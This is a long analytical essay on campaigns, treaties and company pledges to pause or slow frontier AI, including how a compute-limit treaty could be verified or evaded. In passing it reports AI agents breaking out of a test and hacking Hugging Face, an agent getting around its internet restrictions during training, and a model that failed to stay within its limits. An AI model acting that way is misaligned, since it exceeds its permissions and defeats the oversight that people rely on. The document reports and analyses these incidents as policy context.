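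Advocates disagree about which demand is the moderate one. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban rather than a slowdown. He says that slowing down would not remove the danger, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would let other AI development continue. On this view, a ban would restrict today's industry less than a slowdown would. But someone would have to decide in advance which training runs might lead to superintelligence, and a cautious decision could forbid much of what companies now do.

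In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, but the maximalists didn't settle for that. Sanders repeated his demand for a pause and a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna said that the proposal didn't go nearly far enough, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Sanders had announced his ban nine days earlier, so he wasn't raising his demand in response to a concession. His position is consistent with a belief that a slower race would still end in disaster, but also with the political benefit of opposing AI companies.

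### Polls, summits and laws

Polls show no sign of a large rise in public support from 2023 to 2025, although support should have grown if maximal demands widened what the public would support. About 60% of respondents backed the six-month pause in 2023. In October 2024 PauseAI cited American polls with 64% to 69% in favour of a pause, and the 2025 survey found 64% against building superhuman AI before it was proven safe. The questions differed too much to reveal a small trend. Majorities seem to have supported a pause almost as soon as pollsters asked, so a lack of public support wasn't what made it infeasible.

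Opinion did shift on jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. The 2025 statement came between the two polls, but so did months of news about AI and work, and the statement was mainly about losing control of superintelligence.

The summits offer only limited support for the wideners' view. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, seven months after the letter, and the participating governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had reached the public less than a year before the summit, and many governments would probably have taken up AI without the letter. PauseAI wanted the summits to produce a treaty, and none has. The February 2026 summit, in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit. Lord Hunt, a British peer,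 complained that countries were desperately competing for AI companies' investment, and asked Britain to lead a moratorium (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

Signing the letter didn't cut Musk or Bengio off from the British government, which invited Musk to the first summit and soon afterwards put Bengio in charge of an international scientific report on AI safety. But both were already too prominent to ignore. Less prominent people may have lost access because they called for a halt, but this would be hard to detect, since there would be no public record of a junior policy adviser losing a meeting for that reason.

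If maximal demands hurt moderate ones, the effect should be visible in legislation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. Sanders's bills, which would require much more, have also been stuck in committee. Hawley introduced his bill before the superintelligence statement and the data-centre bill, so neither can explain its slow start. The administration's dislike of mandatory rules is a simpler explanation for the fate of all three bills. There is also no sign that the larger demands helped Hawley's bill, as a radical flank might.

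There is better evidence that the letters shaped what legislators proposed. The findings in Sanders's data-centre bill quote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement to support a pause. His staff clearly found the letters useful, though they might have written the bill anyway. Miotti says ControlAI spent months sharing a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

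These bans came almost a year after the statement, but only weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The timing suggests that this incident was another cause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause* describes it at length. The incident probably made legislators want to act quickly, and the campaigners had already supplied a demand for them to adopt. Reagan's zero option similarly went unused until a new Soviet leader had reasons to want it.

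The halts that have taken effect are local, and they mostly concern something other than advanced AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) reports that more than 100 American communities had passed data-centre moratoriums by the day Sanders introduced his bill. Local opposition had stalled or cancelled $98 billion of projects in one quarter of 2025, months before he first spoke up, so he was following this movement at least as much as leading it. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in July 2026. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that by December the state's legislators were pressing the governor to sign stricter rules.

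In the November elections, voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 on data centres, according to a count cited in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Their main complaints were about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A developer that solved those problems could win over many of these voters without making its AI any safer.

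## A draft treaty to halt AI development, and whether it could be verified

Most public calls for a halt leave governments to work out who would enforce it and how to detect violations. Four researchers at MIRI tried to answer both questions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, and they call their numbers guesses. But critics can assess the draft clause by clause, which they can't do with the one-sentence call of October 2025.

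### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in PauseAI's proposal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the draft's limit. MIRI set the limit below the amount of computing used to train the best models because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit, and many of them are free to download. The draft would let people keep using these models but would forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any of them.

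Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would have to show them its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft also limits who can hold chips, measuring computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the training limit while staying under the chip limit would take a long time. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track the chips to a declared site.

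The rules on research go furthest. They cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training AI across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. A new international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

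### Who would decide

An executive council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could act only when both agreed. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in 1946, but MIRI's draft keeps it for these two countries. Inspectors from both countries could work continuously at declared sites, but a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's unanimous approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, and the council could not find a member in violation without that member's vote. The Soviet offer of November 1946 had a similar weakness. MIRI's partial answer is that both countries would also run their own intelligence operations, and a refusal to admit inspectors would presumably alarm the other side.

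Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage another country's AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if that country had never joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

This looks like one of Nogee's jokers, since Washington is unlikely to promise in advance not to respond to a strike on an American data centre. But MIRI says a treaty might not need to spell this out, and that similar agreements often leave it implicit. MIRI seems willing to drop the wording, though it considers the threat behind it essential.

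MIRI also outlines a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. Someone who hoped the treaty would be rejected would have little use for such a plan, although writing one takes little effort.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. MIRI rated how useful various methods would be for checking another country, for clusters of different sizes. The ratings are the drafters' judgement, and nobody has tested them in practice.

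| Method | 10,000 H100s or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | No use | No use |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Very useful | No use | No use | No use |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

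Satellites and electricity records can already help find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips are computing. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so a site of that size needs a substation and gives off heat that a satellite can detect. A government could hide such a site inside another facility that uses a lot of power, so MIRI suggests that inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that they are still producing aluminium.

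A chip registry would start with declarations by owners, which officials would compare with the sales records of chip and server makers. This would expose a company that bought chips openly and failed to declare them. No worldwide registry exists, but creating one would take political agreement more than new technology. New chips would be fairly easy to add, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. (China has its own smaller industry, which inspectors would have to cover separately.)

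Old chips are a bigger problem. MIRI thinks smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Those chips may not appear in any record that an inspector could trust.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also propose a registry, with identity checks on buyers and a record of each chip's movements. They argue that credible mechanisms for a pause already exist, but concede that some are not ready to use. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so their optimism is not independent support for MIRI's plan.

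Inspections work for data centres of almost any size, because a person standing in one can see what it is. But inspectors first need to know which building to visit, and below 100 chips that information would probably have to come from sales records or an informer.

### Checking what known chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper of July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

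1. The country used its declared chips in the way it reported.
2. Those uses complied with the rules.
3. It didn't also use the declared chips for something it left out.
4. It has no other large collection of chips.

A cheater only needs to get one false claim past the inspectors, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers, three of which use technology and three of which rely on people.

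One technical layer of verification checks records of computing work. Suppose a company reports that it spent March running a chatbot. It would keep a log of the code, the data and some intermediate results, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate. To find work missing from the log, the inspectors would use the data centre's power use to estimate how much computing its chips had done. If the estimate was 100 units and the log covered only 80, the company would have to account for the other 20.

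These methods aren't ready. Nobody has built the trusted computers, and researchers still need reliable ways to spot code and data designed to fool the partial rerun.

Another layer would use devices on the cables between chips to intercept the data the chips exchange. Technicians could add these devices to existing data centres, so they are attractive for monitoring chips already in use. It is difficult to prove from the intercepted data that the chips did only what the company claimed, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem too.

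Features built into the chips could also help with monitoring. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's activity. Confidential computing lets an inspector test a company's model without seeing it. The inspector might receive only a pass or a fail, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets. Nvidia and other designers have built or announced versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers could break the existing versions. MIRI, relying on a 2024 estimate, thinks chips secure enough to resist a government cheating in secret are two to five years away.

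Cruder methods may be available sooner. With 2025 techniques, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when only running one. If inspectors replaced a data centre's fast cables with slow ones, the owner could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors could then monitor the cables instead of the code. They could also require the owner to switch the chips off, which the draft demands wherever inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing.

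The hardwired pause proposed in October 2026 would build a similar restriction into new chips, which would spare inspectors much of this work in the long run. But it would not restrict the training chips already in use. MIRI insists on tracking those down, even if they become a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored.

All this concerns training. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for running them to speed up the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the more AI research such systems can do, the less a ban on training achieves by itself. Inspectors would then have to check what people were asking the models to do, which MIRI says would be more invasive and might become impossible.

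The layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start all three soon, and each could expose any kind of violation, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

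### A hidden training run

Suppose a government that has signed the treaty wants to secretly train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could do this in about 117 days. The government could hide the chips in three ways.

It could put 1,000 smuggled chips in one building. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts, plus cooling, which is too little for electricity monitoring to pick out. Satellites might help a little. The chips would not be in the registry, so the inspectors' best hope would be a tip from an informer or from an intelligence agency that had been watching the smugglers.

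It could instead divide the chips among 63 sites with 16 at each. The treaty lets people keep sets of this size undeclared unless they connect them to work together. Connecting the sites would break the rules, but no single site would look suspicious, since each would draw only about 11 kilowatts. Buying the chips in small lots would also attract less attention than one large order.

If the run were divided, the sites would have to exchange results over slower connections. If this halved their speed, the run would take nearly eight months. Intelligence agencies might also notice the traffic between sites. The draft bans research on training across scattered sites because better methods would make the slow connections matter less.

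More sites also mean more people who might talk. Suppose 100 people know about the run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 33%. If 100 people know but the government has chosen them carefully enough that each has only a 0.2% chance of talking, it falls to 18%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A whistleblower programme might therefore work well against a company that has to hire in the open labour market but badly against an intelligence service.

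Finally, the government could use chips in a declared data centre. It could get the 1,000 it needs by diverting 1% of the chips at a site with 100,000. If inspectors could estimate the site's total computing only to within 3%, they couldn't detect the diversion from that estimate. Devices on the cables or secure chips might still reveal it, once they work. The government could also split the run between declared and hidden chips, so that neither part was large enough to stand out. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the alarm threshold for each part at half the level that would count as a violation overall.

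This run would be hard to catch because it is small by the field's standards. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the low end of that range, two thousand H100s running for three months can do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times as much as MIRI would allow. So even if all six layers worked as intended, they might not reliably detect a run just above MIRI's limit. But the hidden run would produce a model well behind the frontier of 2026, so missing it would be less serious, at least at first.

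### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, a 10^24 limit would mean less and less:

| Years after the treaty | FLOP needed to match a model trained with 10^24 at the start | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
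| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, anyone could train such a model without asking permission, on chips that nobody had to declare. Developers who obeyed the limit could also train more capable models, because a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in the third year would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger using the original methods.

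Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A similar invention during the halt could make the limits obsolete before inspectors heard of it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limits whenever developers reach a known level of ability with less computing than before. But each reduction would bring more chips and more people under the treaty, and MIRI warns that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try.

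This is why MIRI wants to restrict research. The restrictions would have to work extremely well, because MIRI thinks the halt might last for decades. For the computing needed to stay above 10^22 FLOP for thirty years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 17% a year, compared with the recent 200%. If the restrictions worked only moderately well and efficiency improved by 50% a year, the computing needed would fall below 10^22 FLOP after about eleven years.

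Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit on computing to hold indefinitely. They would use verification to make sure governments understand new AI abilities before those abilities spread, and have time to prepare defences. MIRI replies that some threats, perhaps including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against, in which case a temporary limit would only postpone the danger.

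### Third countries and the end of the halt

In March 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball put five questions to people who want the United States and China to agree to a halt. He asked what conditions would end the halt, who would judge whether they had been met, and what would happen if the two sides disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints the questions.

MIRI suggests several possible conditions for ending the halt. One is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others are an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. But these conditions appear in MIRI's explanation of the plan, not in the articles of the treaty, which has no end date. Both countries would have to agree to change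 its main terms, so the halt would continue if they disagreed.

A country that wanted to resume AI development could leave with twelve months' notice. It would first have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. A small country might have to comply, but a superpower that had decided its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to. So the halt would probably last as long as both Washington and Beijing wanted it to.

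Ball also asked whether the United States would have to stop its citizens from investing in AI elsewhere, and revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to keep them from leaving. The draft does require members to stop people from funding prohibited research, which would take some control over investment. It doesn't ban travel, but governments would keep track of where researchers worked and interview them, and MIRI points to a programme that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs after the Cold War. Tracking would show that a researcher had moved to a country outside the treaty but wouldn't bring her back. That country could face sanctions or worse, and would find it hard to buy chips because members would normally refuse to sell to it.

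His last question was whether the agreement therefore has to be global, and MIRI agrees that it does. It estimates that an American halt alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. It expects the two powers together to persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. A strictly bilateral halt would be easier to negotiate but would only delay AI development.

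### Detection without enforcement

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody can make the violator stop, which is especially hard when the violator is a superpower. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors report nuclear violations and leave the response to governments, Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving on to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips and partial penalties.

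Between the United States and China, the most believable penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes training too. In the example of the hidden run, the cheating side trains its model for 117 days. A country with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could match that run in little more than a day. So if the danger is that a rival gets ahead, detection alone removes most of the gain from a small violation.

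But if the danger is superintelligence that no one can control, a second country racing to build it makes matters worse. MIRI is mainly worried about losing control, so it can't rely on retaliation in kind and resorts to sabotage and air strikes. Someone who thinks a halt is mainly about the balance of power can accept a treaty with much gentler enforcement.

The same large data centres would let a government defy the treaty openly and quickly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass MIRI's limit in about three hours, too fast for anyone to respond even though everyone would know. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take about four months on the same chips, which leaves time for diplomacy or force. So the treaty gives useful warning of a very large run but almost none of a run just over its limit. MIRI estimates that dismantling both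 the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen the warning to a decade or more. But people would then lose the existing AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

### How much surveillance

Ball observed that autocracies commonly control money and movement. MIRI admits that a government could abuse the powers in its draft, but argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Anyone else will see the treaty as a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from an unlikely danger.

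Monitoring large data centres would be a fairly ordinary kind of regulation, since few private individuals own more than 16 H100s and American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors. Monitoring researchers would be more intrusive. MIRI puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any of them might have a useful idea.

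The ban on publishing might also fail in an American court. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

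### What inspectors could check now

Governments could verify almost immediately that construction of very large data centres had stopped, using satellites, electricity records and site visits. They could also confirm that a known site was switched off. MIRI thinks they could register every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days, although this assumes they had been tracking chips before the treaty took effect.

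Methods for confirming that a busy data centre is only serving customers, without revealing its owner's secrets, will probably take years more to develop. In the meantime, governments could accept slow cables and resident inspectors, or switch more chips off. Registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take about two years even on MIRI's schedule.

The research rules may never be verifiable. A few people could develop a new approach to AI on ordinary computers, without a data centre or unusual purchases. MIRI itself thinks a determined intelligence service would probably notice large efforts but might miss small ones. A government could therefore accept a halt of a year or two on large training runs with some confidence that its rival was complying. It could have much less confidence in a halt lasting decades, because that depends on stopping research that would let a violator manage with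 fewer chips.

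## AI companies that ask for a coordinated slowdown

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whether or not its competitors paused too. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

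On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop together under the same rules and be able to check one another. Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would achieve much less.

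On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

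1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This needs government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

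None of these requests is a maximal demand. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some readers still took the requests as demands to stop. The Fudan analysts, for example, describe the June statement as a call to halt frontier research.

### What a conditional promise costs

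A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does risks little when the others are unlikely to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down would cost the company $10 million and there is a 2% chance that the others will agree. The promise then costs $200,000 on average. If it earns the company $1 million worth of goodwill from regulators and recruits, a company with no wish to slow down gains by making it, as long as the chance of agreement is below 10%. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown would make the same promise, so the promise is close to cheap talk, meaning that it reveals little about what the company wants.

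The condition may still be reasonable, because a company willing to slow down with its rivals could be right that slowing alone would only give them the lead. But the February 2026 change made Anthropic less likely to have to pause. Under the old policy, its own safeguards could trigger a pause, whereas under the new one the decision also depended on its competitors.

A sincere company should work on the obstacles to meeting its condition, whereas an insincere one might try to keep the condition out of reach by adding to the list of countries that have to join or asking for inspections that nobody can yet carry out. Anthropic's record is mixed. It says that a worthwhile slowdown would need to include laboratories in several countries, which in practice means China as well, but in a paper about 2028 it also urges democracies to keep their lead and not make it easier for China's Communist Party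 to catch up. Beijing has less reason to join a slowdown that would keep it in second place. However, Amodei put first the one step that Anthropic could take alone, and he presents it as the key to verifying any later limits.

The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that all the relevant parties joined, a question he credits to fellow blogger Scott Alexander. Amodei has given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone joined. If Amodei would still refuse, then other countries' absence isn't what keeps him from supporting a pause. He could still sincerely want a slowdown, which is all he has asked for.

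### Rivals, employees and the White House

In September the chance of a coordinated slowdown seemed to rise. Sam Altman, who had earlier called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind among the supporters, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, among those who disagreed. Agreeing also committed the supporters to little, since nobody had yet proposed a numerical limit on the speed of AI development.

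Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He would be right if every company could be trusted to do this, but companies can't see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

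In July, between Anthropic's June statement and Amodei's essay, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to slow AI development. Amodei linked to the letter when he gave his own goal the same name. Employees are also part of his audience. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

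A reputation for caution helps a company hire, so even an insincere company has a reason to want one. But employees are harder to fool than the public, because many of them know what the company is training.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Amodei noted that the steps in the accord are similar to his embedded evaluators. It apparently doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, which would explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign it two weeks after their chief executives disagreed with a slowdown. The accord let Trump, who had rejected new rules, respond to public alarm without passing a law.

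### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic began carrying out its commitment within five weeks. It chose METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

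Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. No other evaluator has as much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and that those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval before publishing.

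METR had reached this point in stages. For a pilot review in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026).

Companies that had accepted the idea of inspection still bargained over the latest terms. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. As with the American inspection demands of 1987, the companies may have made the offer sincerely before working out what they would have to show. Their worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents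 in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes that no sensitive information got out.

thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", since the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee would see. This is true of the wording, though an evaluator may not need a model's architecture to find out whether a company has started a training run or ignored a warning from its own staff.

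### A test of how much outsiders learn

On 5 November METR published the results of a separate investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

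Few outsiders can check this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) observes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

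Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reply reflects the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and only METR and Anthropic know how far it justifies each redaction. Under the newer agreement for the embedded team, Anthropic may redact less, so the team's first reports should show whether the categories it can redact really are narrow.

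Even so, access revealed something the public could not have learned. Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it left readers with a calmer impression than the full document would have.

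METR's result mostly covers progress made before Amodei published his September essay, so it can't prove that he was ignoring his own advice, as some people concluded. It does show how hard a slowdown would be to enforce. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. If companies had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times the old pace, investigators who had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data could have found the company within the limit by one calculation and far over it by another.

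OpenAI proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, but it didn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next word of a text, as a shared measure of progress. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

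### Pauses that companies paid for

OpenAI gave up more through its actions in 2026 than through its proposal. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused nearly all training and testing of its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

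Outsiders can see that a model isn't on sale, though not why, and they can see almost nothing of a training pause. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to coordination, since its agents had already broken into another company's systems and the next break-in might have been worse. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wants its rivals restrained, and better evidence that it will accept losses to keep its AI under control. They also make its promise to slow down alongside others easier to believe, because it had already stopped when others hadn't.

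Anthropic's main sacrifice was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. He said the delay was not a response to any particular incident and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

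Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It kept releasing products, and had announced new versions of two of its models on 9 November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and the shares had since dipped below their offering price of $83, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, and Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise. But if investors regularly reward delays, a company that cares only about its share price will announce them too, and a delay will stop being a costly signal. Because the announcement came after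 the share sale, Anthropic also didn't face the main financial risk, that a fall in the price would reduce what it raised.

### What Amodei asks of the law

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. He had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. His November essay outlines a law with five principles. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes:

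| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports |
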